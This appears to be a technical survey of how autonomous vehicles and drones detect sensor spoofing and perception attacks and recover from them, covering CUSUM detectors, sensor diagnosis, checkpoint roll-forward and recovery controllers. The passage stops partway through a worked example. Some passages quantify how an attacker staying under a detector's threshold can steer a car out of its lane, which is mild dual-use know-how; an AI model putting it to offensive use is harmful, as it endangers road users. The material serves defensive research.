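The car needs accurate tracking as well as speed. The survey reports that the attack cut a standard tracking score from 57 to 1, and TrackShield isn't designed to restore it. The defended tracker followed fewer than two objects on average in a scene where it normally followed about 20, because it deleted genuine new objects along with the phantoms. A planner that receives this output on time may still treat the road as nearly empty. Gu and colleagues also tested only attacks designed against the undefended tracker, so an attacker who adapts to the limits might do better.

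The simpler limit tested in *TrackFlood* has the same trade-off. For one detector, admitting at most 10 boxes per frame reduced the slowdown from 8% to 1% but also discarded 58% of the boxes in normal images, a loss that outweighs the benefit against such a mild attack.

A limit on work can still give the car time to recover, provided the car treats the resulting picture of its surroundings as suspect. In a separate TrackShield run that switched from normal to attacked images, at least one limit took effect on the first attacked frame, so reaching a limit could serve as an early warning. But the limits are close to the workload of the busiest 1% of normal frames, so an ordinary crowded street would sometimes trigger the warning too.

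## What an alarm must tell the system

If an alarm reports only that a car is under attack, the car's controller can either ignore every sensor and steer without feedback, or keep using all of them, including the corrupted ones. To do better, the controller needs the alarm to identify which inputs the attacker has corrupted, when the corruption began, and whether the attack is still running.

Suppose an attacker starts shifting a car's GPS position at 10 s and the alarm comes at 12 s. If the car knows that only the GPS readings are false, it can still steer by its cameras and wheel-speed sensors. If it assumes that the attack began with the alarm, it will trust the GPS position from 11.5 s and start its recovery from the wrong place. If it goes back to the GPS at 14 s, when the attacker has only paused, the error will return when the attack resumes.

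Detection is the decision that an attack is under way. Diagnosis identifies the corrupted inputs and the time at which the corruption began, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Catch You if Pay Attention*, call the "who" and the "when". Isolation removes those inputs from the control loop so that they no longer affect the commands. (In the older literature on faults, "isolation" often means locating the faulty component, which counts as diagnosis here.)

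### How a residual detector works

Many detectors compare each measurement with a prediction of what the sensor should read. The difference is the residual. Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, predict the readings with a neural network trained on attack-free driving. They then add up the residuals using a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

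```
r[t] = y[t] − ŷ[t]
S[t] = max(0, S[t−1] + |r[t]| − λ)
alarm if S[t] > τ
```

Here y[t] is the measurement, ŷ[t] the prediction and τ the threshold. At every step the detector subtracts the allowance λ, which Akowuah and Kong call the drift, so that ordinary small errors don't accumulate. Simpler detectors test each residual on its own or average the residuals over a window of recent readings.

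The next table uses made-up numbers for a speed sensor that takes 20 readings a second and normally has a residual of 0.1 m/s. An attack raises the residual to 0.5 m/s and holds it there. Separately, a pothole raises it to 0.8 m/s for three readings.

| Test | Time to detect the attack | False alarm at the pothole? |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading above 0.6 | never | yes |
| Average of last 10 readings above 0.3 | 0.30 s | yes |
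| Average of last 40 readings above 0.3 | 1.05 s | no |
| CUSUM, λ = 0.2, τ = 1.5 | 0.30 s | yes |
| CUSUM, λ = 0.2, τ = 3.0 | 0.55 s | no |
| CUSUM, λ = 0.4, τ = 1.5 | 0.80 s | no |
| CUSUM, λ = 0.5, τ = 1.5 | never | no |

The single-reading test does worst, since it misses the attack and raises a false alarm at the pothole. A longer window avoids the false alarm but more than triples the delay. With CUSUM, doubling the threshold avoids the false alarm with less added delay than doubling the allowance. However, a higher threshold only postpones the false alarm if a small error persists, such as one from a worn tyre, because the sum will eventually pass any threshold if the average residual stays above λ. The last row shows that an attack can also go undetected, because a residual at or below λ never triggers an alarm, however long it lasts.

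### Shortening the delay as danger approaches

Akowuah and Kong argue that no single setting suits a whole journey. A car 200 m from an obstacle can wait for more evidence, while one 50 m away has to accept more false alarms in exchange for speed. Their detector therefore adjusts λ as it runs:

1. For each sensor, it takes the fastest rise and fall found in recorded normal driving and estimates how soon the reading could reach an unsafe value at that rate. The shortest of these times is the detection deadline.
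2. It looks up a value of λ whose expected delay is shorter than the deadline, in a table that the designers prepared from earlier tests.
3. It runs the CUSUM test with that λ.

The researchers tested the detector on about 2.5 hours of recordings from one passenger car. The recordings contained no attacks, so they altered the data to create six kinds, each lasting 10 s. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthened the detection delay from 0.30 to 1.40 s for a fixed offset and from 0.42 to 4.63 s for replayed old data. The detector missed no attacks in this range. A detector with a fixed time window also found every kind of attack, but only after the deadline, because it could raise an alarm only when its window ended.

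The paper's results conflict in one important case, where the attacker changes the reading gradually. According to the text, a λ of 0.25 or less met a one-second deadline, but the table of delays lists 1.57 s even at λ = 0.2. The general relationship between λ and delay is clear, but the evidence that the method can meet a one-second deadline against such an attack is weak.

The detection deadline also leaves no time to respond, because it is the moment when the system might enter the unsafe set. In the earlier lane example, this deadline would allow a delay of 1.22 s instead of 0.89 s. Kong's *Sensor Attack Detection and Recovery in Cyber-Physical Systems* lists coordinating detection with recovery as a research task.

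The deadline comes from the current sensor readings, which may be false. An attacker who makes an obstacle seem far away also makes the detector more lenient.

Later work applies the same idea to detection windows. *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS* (Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong) proposes a variable window for cars. *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests an adaptive detector in simulators and on a small-scale vehicle.

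### Finding the corrupted sensors

Tracing an error to its source is hard because the estimator combines sensor readings, so one false reading can disturb several estimated quantities. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes DeLorean, a system built to trace such errors on drones and small ground vehicles.

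After an alarm, DeLorean measures how much each physical quantity, such as position, speed or tilt, changed within the last two time steps and within the two before them. If both changes exceed a limit, it treats the quantity as corrupted and traces the corruption to the sensor that supplies it, for example the gyroscope for tilt. The limit is the median change plus three standard deviations, measured on 15 to 25 attack-free missions per vehicle. DeLorean organises the calculation with a factor graph, a model that links each observed error to the probable condition of its sensor.

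Requiring two large changes filters out brief disturbances, but it may also miss some attacks. If a false GPS position jumps 20 m once and then stays there, only one of the two changes is large. The rule as published seems better suited to readings that keep changing.

Dash and colleagues compared DeLorean's diagnosis with three methods that only test each quantity's residual against a threshold. In simulated attacks on one to four types of sensor, DeLorean identified the attacked sensors in 95% of cases on average, compared with 56 to 63% for the other methods.

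They also measured what diagnosis adds to recovery. Both systems in the next table use the same kind of recovery controller, but the one without diagnosis ignores all sensors after an alarm. A mission succeeds if the vehicle ends within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling. The delay is the increase in mission time.

| Sensor types attacked | Success without diagnosis | Success with diagnosis | Delay without | Delay with |
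|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

The results in the last row are identical, and there the attacker corrupts all five types, leaving diagnosis no good sensor to keep in use. The gains in the other rows therefore very probably come from the sensors that diagnosis kept.

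Flights with a real drone show how those sensors help. Dash and colleagues attacked its GPS and accelerometers during take-off, when it was supposed to climb to 10 m. Without diagnosis, the drone also ignored its working altitude sensor, wrongly estimated that it was still too low, and climbed to 18 m. With diagnosis, it strayed at most 1.5 m from its planned path. They attacked the drone again during landing. It touched down 15 m from its destination without diagnosis and at the destination with it, although the landing attack lasted 30 s in the flight without diagnosis and only 20 s in the other.

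Diagnosis can also catch false alarms. If no sensor looks corrupted, the car or drone need not start a recovery. In simulations with 15 km/h wind and 20 missions per method, the detectors raised false alarms in 15 to 20% of missions, but DeLorean wrongly identified a sensor as corrupted in only one mission (5%).

These results support selective isolation well for drones but are less informative about cars. The researchers emulated the attacks in software and tested without obstacles. On a real road, a car that ends up 10 m from its intended position may have hit a building.

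### When the attack began and whether it has ended

The detection delay depends on the attack's size, so a designer can't find the start of an attack by subtracting a typical delay from the alarm time. Wang and colleagues estimate the start with a neural network that uses attention, which gives each recent time step a weight based on how much it matters to the next prediction. These weights vary little in normal operation and tend to jump when false data arrive, even if the residuals are still too small to trigger an alarm. The program records the time of each jump and, when the alarm comes, reports the most recent time as the start of the attack.

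On a simulated drone with 20 time steps a second, the best version of the method misjudged the start of the attack by 13 steps (0.66 s) on average. The alarm came 21 steps (1.05 s) after the start. Depending on the type of network, the method reduced the error by 33 to 60% compared with using the alarm time as the estimate. It added less than 2.4 ms of computing per step on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. In a test on a model car with its wheels off the ground, the attack began at step 152, the alarm came at step 166, and the method identified the start accurately.

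The average error doesn't show whether the estimates are early or late, which matters for recovery. An early estimate makes the system discard some good data, while a late one makes it trust corrupted data. The method may tend to estimate late, because the weights also jump when the vehicle receives a new target, such as a different heading. If a new target arrives between the start of the attack and the alarm, the program overwrites the correct time with a later one. Wang and colleagues also report that noise can cause errors in the estimate when the attack is small. A recovery system should therefore shift the estimate earlier by a safety margin before deciding which data to trust.

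Knowing when an attack has ended is harder still. DeLorean leaves its recovery mode when the detector stops reporting an attack, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the attack is over. Akowuah and Kong's CUSUM statistic returns to zero after each alarm, so even an unchanged attack produces no further alarm until the statistic has built up again. In their slowest case, that could take more than 4 s. An attacker can also pause, or move to another sensor as in the switching attacks described earlier.

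A safer rule would be to keep a suspect sensor isolated until it has agreed with the trusted sensors for longer than the longest known detection delay. For the GPS attacks in the DeLorean study, that would mean more than 15 to 18 s. But the vehicle would have to operate with less data during that time, even if the attack had already stopped.

### Detecting attacks on camera-based driving

Learned perception needs a different kind of check, because every pixel of the next camera image is hard to predict. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) look for inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views and between successive images. They first measured how much damage undetected attacks cause.

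They ran two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator on a 1,130 m route with heavy traffic. The test was closed-loop, meaning that each steering or braking command affected what the cameras saw next. The attacks altered only the camera images:

- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.
- SNAL ("Steal Now, Attack Later") makes small changes to the digital image so that the software sees objects that don't exist.
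- ESIA, an electromagnetic attack, interferes with the camera's circuits and puts coloured strips across the picture.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. A system that completes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. Transfuser also scored 36 when the attack blurred only one frame in 11, about two a second.

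| Frames blurred | Transfuser score | Interfuser score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its commands, and its score generally fell less, but the controller also made it so cautious that it ran out of time even without an attack. The other attacks had less regular effects. Under the strongest interference, Transfuser stopped almost at once when every frame was affected but scored 100 when every fourth frame was. Interfuser sometimes did better under attack than without one. Sahu and colleagues give one score per setting on a single route, so small differences mean little, but the collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss as chance.

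The detector AD² takes images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments. A network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module compares the cameras with each other, another compares the two moments, and a final layer labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks. Its training images came from one route and its 4,450 test samples from another. AD² classified all the test samples correctly, compared with 98.1% for CyberDet, an earlier detector. AD² took 0.16 ms per sample on a workstation graphics processor.

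AD² achieved this perfect score on the same three types of attack it was trained on. A method trained only on clean images could not distinguish SNAL images from clean ones, which suggests that AD² might also miss an unfamiliar attack. The 1,780 clean test samples are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate over hours of driving. AD² also identifies the type of attack but not the affected camera, so its alarm doesn't indicate which view the car should keep using.

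The detector was tested only on recorded images. The low driving scores are for the undefended systems, and there is no score for a car that detects the attack and responds. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that could park the car safely, but leave this to future work.

They also acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who know about the detector. They expect such attacks to be difficult because the attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That reason is plausible for the blur and interference attacks, but it doesn't apply to SNAL, which changes the digital image directly.

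### Attacks that raise no alarm

Stealthy attacks are the basis of a general argument against reactive recovery:

1. Recovery starts only after an alarm.
2. The detector raises an alarm only when the residuals exceed its limit.
3. An attacker who knows the detector can keep the residuals within that limit.
4. False readings within the limit can still drive the machine into the unsafe set.
5. Therefore an attacker can cause harm without ever triggering a recovery.

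Premises 1 and 2 describe how these systems work. Akowuah and Kong don't rule out stealthy attacks on their own detector, but they doubt that premise 3 often holds in practice. Their predictor learns how sensors vary together, so an attacker may have to falsify many of them at once and keep them consistent. This is an obstacle where several sensors measure related things, but one poorly cross-checked sensor can be enough to hide an attack. Dash and colleagues found that constant small errors in all sensors at once led to an alarm within 3.3 s, while an attack on GPS alone stayed hidden for 15 to 18 s.

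The main reply concerns premise 4. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep each error small, which limits the damage per unit of time. With CUSUM, the limit follows from the formula. If no alarm occurs in n steps, then

```
|r[1]| + |r[2]| + … + |r[n]| ≤ nλ + τ
```

Suppose a car reads its position 20 times a second, with λ = 0.5 cm and τ = 10 cm. Because it predicts each position from the previous reading, errors from false readings add up. The hidden error can grow by at most 10 cm per second, plus a total of 10 cm from the threshold τ. A car with 85 cm of clearance would therefore take at least 7.5 s to reach the line. In that time, another source, such as a camera pointed at the lane markings, could reveal the error.

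The reply is sound, but it covers only the speed of the damage, not the total. It fails if the attack can continue indefinitely and the car has no independent source of correction. It also fails if the margin is small. With 25 cm of clearance, the same car could reach the line in 1.5 s, and an attacker can wait for such a moment. A less accurate prediction model has a similar effect, because the designer must choose a larger λ to avoid constant false alarms. At λ = 2 cm, even the centred car could reach the line in about 1.9 s.

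A slow attack can also corrupt the data needed for recovery. Dash and colleagues gradually increased the false readings on a simulated drone, causing an error of 3.28 m before the alarm sounded about 15 s into the attack. By then, DeLorean had stored corrupted states as trustworthy. The drone still recovered because an error of that size matters little in open air. The same error would put a car in the next lane, and a recovery that used those records would start from the wrong position.

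The reply may not apply to learned perception, because it assumes that a small change in the input has a small physical effect. SNAL changed each pixel only slightly, yet Transfuser collided several times on a route that it otherwise completed without a collision. An attack that hides a pedestrian for one second doesn't need to build up gradually.

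## Rebuilding a trustworthy estimate after sensors are compromised

After a system isolates a corrupted sensor, its controller still needs an estimate of what that sensor measured. For example, a car that has stopped using its GPS still needs its position to steer. It can predict that position from older data, estimate it from the sensors that still work, or combine the two.

### Keeping records that are old enough to trust

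*Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery*, by Kong, Xu and colleagues, describes how to keep the older data. At every control step, their program records the estimated state and the controller's command in a buffer that covers the last N steps. When a record leaves the buffer without an alarm, it becomes the trusted checkpoint and the program deletes the previous one.

After an alarm, every state in the buffer is suspect, but the recorded commands are still useful. Even where the commands were harmful, the record accurately shows what the actuators did to the car.

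The buffer has to cover more time than the detection delay. In the earlier GPS example, the attack starts at 10 s and the alarm comes at 12 s. By then, a one-second buffer would have released the state from 11 s, one second into the attack, as a trusted checkpoint. A 2.5-second buffer would supply the state from 9.5 s, before the attack began. Designers should plan for the longest likely delay rather than the average.

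Kong and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't alter the stored records and that the actuators carried out their commands. If either assumption fails, the method starts from false data with no sign of the error.

### Rolling the state forward

A database can go back to its last backup, but a car can't return to where it was 2.5 s ago. The program therefore rolls the checkpoint forward to the present, as the deadline calculation does in its first two steps:

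```
x̂[k] = A^N x̄[k−N] + A^(N−1) B u[k−N] + … + A B u[k−2] + B u[k−1]
```

Here x̄[k−N] is the checkpoint from N steps ago and each u is a recorded command. The matrix A describes how the state changes in one step without any command, and B describes the effect of a command.

Suppose a car's controller runs 10 steps per second. Its checkpoint is one second old and records a position of 100 m and a speed of 20 m/s. The controller has since commanded steady braking at 2 m/s², so the equation gives a present position of 119.1 m and a speed of 18 m/s. The calculation does not use the false GPS reading, which may be 110 m. The program keeps using current measurements from the intact sensors.

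Here too, the errors add up with each step. In this example, let the checkpoint be wrong by up to 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s. Let wind and slopes change the speed by up to 0.02 m/s per step without the model's knowledge, which is roughly the effect of an unmapped 2% gradient. The largest possible position error, in metres, is then

```
0.1 + 0.01 N + 0.001 N (N − 1)
```

| Time since checkpoint | Steps | Error with the model alone | Error with a trusted speed sensor |
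|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 | 0.29 m | 0.20 m |
| 2 s | 20 | 0.68 m | 0.30 m |
| 5 s | 50 | 3.05 m | 0.60 m |
| 10 s | 100 | 11.0 m | 1.10 m |

With the model alone, speed errors build up and the position error grows roughly with the square of the time. The last column extends the published equation to show how much one good sensor helps. It assumes that a speed sensor accurate to 0.1 m/s feeds the calculation at every step. Kong and colleagues mention a vehicle detector that works on 100 s of data. In this example, a checkpoint 100 s old would allow an error of about a kilometre, so a slow detector can make checkpointing useless for a moving car.

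In a test of the method, a simulated motor was supposed to turn at a speed of 2, and an attack added 1.5 to the speed reading from second 3 to second 6. Without recovery, the true speed fell to 0.5 while the reading stayed at 2. With recovery, the program took over after 0.2 s and brought the speed back close to 2, and the speed drifted only slightly until the sensor was good again.

A second test used a small vehicle made with Lego motors, whose two front wheels had to spin at equal speed. A false reading stopped the left wheel, so the vehicle kept turning. Recovery began one second after the attack and made the wheel speeds nearly equal again, although the difference then grew slowly. The paper shows one run with recovery and one without, so the test demonstrates that the method can work but not how often it does.

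### Virtual sensors built from a physical model

Drones need replacement readings much faster than this. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which sound waves disturb a quadrotor's gyroscopes. The gyroscopes report that the aircraft is rolling at 0.8 radians per second, the controller counters a roll that isn't happening, and the quadrotor turns over and crashes.

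One defence runs a virtual sensor beside each real one. Its developers record normal flights and use standard software to fit a linear model of the vehicle, which for a quadrotor has 12 state variables. The defence then converts each state the model predicts into the reading the sensor should give, for example altitude into air pressure. If the differences between real and predicted readings add up to more than a threshold, the defence switches to the virtual sensor.

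The predictions drift, so in normal operation the program resets them to the real readings at regular intervals, every 575 ms on the quadrotor used in the tests. It also estimates the wind from the average error over each interval and corrects the predictions in the next interval accordingly. This works in a steady wind but not in a sudden gust.

The resets create a weakness that Kong and colleagues' buffer avoids. If an attack begins just before a reset and hasn't yet crossed the threshold, the virtual sensor copies a false reading. A strong attack would cross the threshold almost at once, but a moderate, constant offset might go undetected.

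The model also represents the vehicle and its controller together and predicts how they should follow the planned motion, so it leaves out any displacement the attack causes before the switch. Kong and colleagues' method includes that displacement because it replays the commands the actuators received.

Choi and colleagues emulated attacks in the software of six vehicles, two of them real, and report successful recovery from all the attacks they considered. When every gyroscope was under attack, the virtual gyroscope wasn't accurate enough by itself, so the program also had to estimate the aircraft's angle from the accelerometer and magnetometer. The researchers present virtual sensors as a temporary measure that gives a vehicle time for an emergency action such as landing.

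### Learned predictors

In *Recovery-by-Learning*, Akowuah, Prasad and colleagues (2021) use a neural network instead of fitting a physical model, which would require the designer to know the form of the vehicle's equations. The network learns how the readings of different sensors vary together over time, and after an alarm it predicts the state from trusted past data. A checkpointing scheme with two sliding windows removes compromised data before it reaches the network. The researchers tested the system on a recorded data set and in a ground-vehicle simulator, and found that it kept the vehicle functioning under attack.

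Lu and colleagues point out that such a network needs training data from normal operation and may fit those data too closely. Its predictions also have no error bound unless someone adds one, whereas a designer can calculate a bound for the roll-forward equation from stated limits on the disturbances. Without a bound, it is harder to decide when to stop using the prediction.

Both kinds of prediction can miss an unexpected change, such as a patch of ice. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is commanded to brake at 4 m/s², but the ice allows only 1 m/s². After two seconds, a model based on normal grip puts the car at 12 m/s and 32 m further on, when it is actually travelling at 18 m/s and has covered 38 m. A network trained on dry roads would probably make much the same mistake. A working accelerometer would register the weak braking immediately, because it measures the car's actual acceleration.

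The estimate should therefore rely first on working sensors and use predictions for what they can't measure. Different sensors can often supply the same quantity. Lu and colleagues describe a method that searches for such substitutes, for example using lidar instead of a camera to find the distance to an obstacle. Dash and colleagues report that their DeLorean system, which keeps using the good sensors, recovered in 93% of cases.

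### Why fewer than half the sensors may be false

If the alarm has identified the false sensors, estimating the state from the remaining ones is straightforward. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi studied the harder case in which the false sensors are unidentified. They proved that a system is guaranteed to reconstruct the state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. It can therefore tolerate at most one false sensor out of three or four, and at most two out of five.

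Suppose a car at 50 m has five position sensors. If two false sensors report 60 m, a majority vote still gives the correct position. If three report 60 m, the car receives the same readings as it would at 60 m with two false sensors reporting 50 m, so no algorithm can distinguish the two situations from the readings alone.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The system is linear and its model is known.
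- The measurements contain no noise, at least in the basic version.
- The attacker may inject any values but controls the same sensors throughout.
- The starting state could be anything, so the system has no trusted history.

A system can reliably recover its true state only if fewer than half its sensors are under attack, but that is not always enough. To tolerate q false sensors, any two different starting states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Consider a car with one GPS receiver and four wheel-speed sensors. If it had started 10 m further along the road, only the GPS readings would differ. Tolerating even one false sensor would require at least three sensors to differ, so the car can't do it, although an attack on GPS would affect only a fifth of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate any number of false sensors below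 half, but real vehicles can easily be exceptions because engineers build many sensors to measure only one thing.

The reconstruction uses readings from several time steps and assumes that the attacked sensors stay the same throughout. If an attacker moves through three of five sensors during that time, all three count as attacked, even though only one gives false readings at any moment.

The half-of-sensors bound applies to a system that has neither a diagnosis nor a trusted past state. If diagnosis has correctly identified four of five identical sensors as false, the fifth is enough. A checkpoint supplies a trusted starting state, so roll-forward estimation works for a while even if every sensor is false. The car with one GPS receiver, for example, can carry on from its last good position.

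Finding the smallest set of compromised sensors that explains the data is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large system. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster approximation that may correct fewer errors. Ten sensors have only 1,024 possible sets to check, so the difficulty matters more for a power grid than for a car.

### The car's own state and the scene around it

All these methods estimate the machine's own state. They work because physics limits how a car can move and the car has a record of its own commands, but it has no such record for other road users.

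A motion model can handle fixed objects, such as a parked lorry, because their positions relative to the car change only as the car moves. It can also extrapolate the path of a moving object that the car was already tracking, though less reliably. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² when the model expects it to keep its speed, the predicted position is wrong by 4 m after one second and by 16 m after two. The model cannot predict the path of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van after the cameras fail, because the checkpoint has no record of the pedestrian.

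A car may therefore be able to locate itself in the lane to within 30 cm but be unable to determine whether the lane is clear. To regain that ability, it needs new observations from a source that the attacker hasn't corrupted.

### Correcting the distance to an obstacle

One way to do this is to use a second sensor to check the first. In Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, the quantity at risk is the distance to a stop sign as measured by a depth camera. A forecasting model called Chronos predicts how the distance should develop, and a very small network with 921 trainable parameters uses the forecast to calculate a correction. A lidar reading determines how much of the correction to apply. Leaving aside an exponent that adjusts the transition, the rule is

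```
w = (|camera − lidar| − low) / (high − low), limited to the range 0 to 1
distance used = camera + w × correction
```

Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 0.5 m, the camera gives 3.0 m, and the lidar gives 2.6 m. The sensors disagree by 0.4 m, so w is 0.75. If the network proposes a correction of −0.5 m, the car uses a distance of about 2.6 m. When the sensors agree to within 0.1 m, the car uses the camera reading unchanged.

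Tsai and colleagues tested the system on a small research car, using recordings made at 1 to 2 m/s. Under the strongest simulated corruption, the system's typical error (root mean square) was 0.32 m, compared with 0.50 m for the forecast alone and 0.60 m for the car's sparse lidar data. They measured these errors against the camera's undisturbed readings because they had no independent measurement of the true distance.

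In driving tests, a patch covered the sign for 0.5 to 3 s, just as the car needed to brake. A stop counted as successful only if the car braked in time.

| Condition | Successful stops |
|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 |
| Attack, no correction | 5 of 30 |
| Attack with correction | 24 of 30 |

The improvement is large, but the paper doesn't explain how ten runs with two stops each add up to 30. The failures occurred mainly in 3 s attacks. The forecast covers only the next 0.32 s, so during a long attack the system has to extrapolate from its own predictions.

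Every attack also began after the car had clearly detected the sign, so the test shows that the system can keep track of a known obstacle but not whether it can discover a hidden one. The system also depends on the lidar. If the lidar gives no reading, the system sets w to 1 and the car applies the full correction without any cross-check.

Tsai and colleagues have yet to run the system on the car's own computer. On a separate computer, processing took about 49 ms per frame, including transmission to and from the car. That is fast enough for a car at 2 m/s, which travels about 10 cm in that time, but a car at 20 m/s would travel about a metre.

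### Restoring an obscured camera image

Paint, mud or a sticker on a lens removes part of the image. *REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026) describes software meant to restore the missing part. The software first checks whether an image is obscured, then classifies the pattern, marks the affected pixels and fills them in. A final quality gate rejects repairs that seem to make the image worse.

Researchers covered 10 to 30% of each image in a driving data set with artificial patterns and ran a standard object detector on 500 of the altered images. The next table gives the share of objects found, counting what the detector found in the clean image as 100%.

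| Repair | Objects found | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | none |
| Median filter, which smooths out specks | 21% | 0.3 ms |
| Telea, which extends the surrounding image | 61% | 8.5 ms |
| LaMa, a network trained to fill gaps | 67% | 170 ms |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 34% | 8,610 ms |
| Copying from a perfectly aligned clean image | 97% | 0.8 ms |

The figure for Stable Diffusion covers the 400 images with large obscured areas. Stable Diffusion's repairs can look convincing, but the detector missed most of the real objects in them and reported 566 objects that it had not found in the clean images. A car moving at 20 m/s would travel 172 m while waiting for one repair. Choudhry and Das therefore keep this method out of the real-time path.

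The 97% is an upper limit, because the program copied the missing pixels from the clean version of the same image. A real car would have to use an earlier frame, and the scene shifts as the car moves. A shift of 2 pixels cut the share of objects found to 80%, and 20 pixels cut it to 60%, about the same as no repair. If a car travels at 20 m/s and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and records 30 frames a second, an object 20 m ahead and 2 m to the side moves more than 3 pixels in the image between frames. Copying old pixels without precise realignment is therefore of little use to a moving car, though it might help a stationary one.

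The full system sends speckled images to the median filter and the rest to Stable Diffusion, the two weakest methods in the table. Without the gate, this lowered the share of objects found to 30%. With the gate, which accepted only a quarter of the repairs, the share was 61%, two percentage points higher than with the images left unrepaired. However, the gate compares each repair with the clean image, which a car on the road does not have. A version that works without the clean image is left to future work.

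The fast part of the system adds 22.7 ms per image before object detection, which takes 145 ms on the computer used in the tests. Its most useful output for a car is probably the map of obscured pixels. The planner can mark the obscured area as unknown and rely on other cameras, radar or lidar there, which is safer than trusting an invented picture of an empty road.

### When an estimate has expired

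Kong and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether an estimate of the machine's own state is accurate enough to use for control. The designer sets the largest error the controller can tolerate. At each step, the program calculates the largest possible error in the estimate and stops using the estimate for control if that error exceeds the limit.

The time starts at the checkpoint, not at the alarm. If the car in the roll-forward example can tolerate an error of 1.5 m, it can rely on the model alone for 3.3 s. A one-second buffer leaves 2.3 s of that after the alarm, and a three-second buffer leaves 0.3 s. A trusted speed sensor would extend the total to 14 s. In the motor simulations, the actual errors were often well below the calculated bound, so the rule may discard a usable estimate. This caution seems justified for a car near other traffic, because the car can't measure its actual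 error.

Some estimates stay usable longer than others. After 10 s of relying on the model alone, the car's position may be wrong by 11 m, which is too much for steering, but its speed is still known to within 2.1 m/s. The program should therefore store an error bound with each estimate and stop providing that estimate when its own bound becomes too large.

An expired estimate also can't be used to decide reliably whether an attack has ended. Choi and colleagues' program returns to the real sensor once its readings have agreed with the virtual sensor's for long enough. If the virtual position has drifted by 3 m, a correct GPS reading will disagree with it by 3 m, while a reading that an attacker has shifted by the same 3 m will match it.

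How long the car can rely on its last view of the scene depends on what could enter its path unseen. On a narrow street, a pedestrian may be standing at the edge of the lane, 85 cm from the side of the car's path. Walking briskly at 2 m/s, the pedestrian would reach that path in 0.43 s. On a motorway with a wide, empty shoulder, a view of a clear lane may stay valid for longer, though vehicles can still change lanes. After the time limit, the planner has to treat the unobserved road as possibly occupied, even if the car knows its own position accurately.

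## Controllers that steer back to safety before a deadline

Even with a good estimate of its position, a car still has to be steered back to its lane. Shallow recovery leaves this to the normal controller, while deep recovery uses a recovery controller, which can plan a return to the target set within a time limit.

### Why repaired data may not be enough

A normal lane-keeping controller corrects small errors around a planned path. It doesn't account for a deadline or an unsafe set, so it doesn't prioritise a quick return over a slow one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues object that earlier work that kept the original controller gave no formal model to show that the system stays safe during recovery.

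An attack can also leave traces in the controller's memory. In the turning vehicle from the deadline experiments, the difference in wheel speed should have been 1 m/s but was about 2.31 m/s when the alarm came. The controller computes its voltage partly from an integral term, which sums past errors, including false ones from the attack. If this term has reached 4.7 volts, which fits the published settings, then even with perfectly repaired data the difference is still about 2.2 m/s after the four 20 ms control steps the deadline allows. It takes about half a second to fall to 1.2 m/s, the edge of the target set. Resetting the term to its correct value at the alarm shortens this to 0.12 s, still longer than the 0.08 s available.

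In this calculation the normal controller is slow but safe, because the difference never reaches the unsafe limit of 2.75 m/s. The published simulations are consistent with this. When an attack subtracted 1.5 m/s from the reading, Kong and colleagues' roll-forward method, which keeps the normal controller, missed the deadline, while the new recovery controller met it.

### The reach-avoid problem

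The recovery controller has to solve what control engineers call a reach-avoid problem. It starts from the state x[0] at the alarm and a deadline of D steps, and it needs commands u[0] to u[D−1] that satisfy four conditions:

```
x[k+1] = A x[k] + B u[k]    the machine moves as the model predicts
u[k] ∈ U                    the actuators can carry out every command
x[k] ∈ S                    every state on the way is safe
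x[D] ∈ T                    the state at the deadline is in the target set
```

S is the safe set, meaning everything outside the unsafe set, and T is the target set.

The last condition fixes the arrival time at step D so the program doesn't have to test every possible arrival time separately, although arriving sooner would be better. This rules out no plans that arrive early as long as T contains only maintainable states, which are states that some constant command can hold, because the system can wait in T until step D. For example, a car stopped on the shoulder is in a maintainable state, unlike one crossing it at 15 m/s.

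The program plans from a single start state, but the real start state could be anywhere in an estimated range, and model errors add uncertainty at every step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore shrink the safe set and the target set by a margin that covers the largest possible error. If the planned states stay inside the smaller sets, the real states stay inside the original ones.

### One case worked by hand

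The turning vehicle has only one state variable, so pen and paper are enough. With steps of 20 ms, its published equation becomes

```
x[k+1] = 0.846 x[k] + 0.0921 u[k]
```

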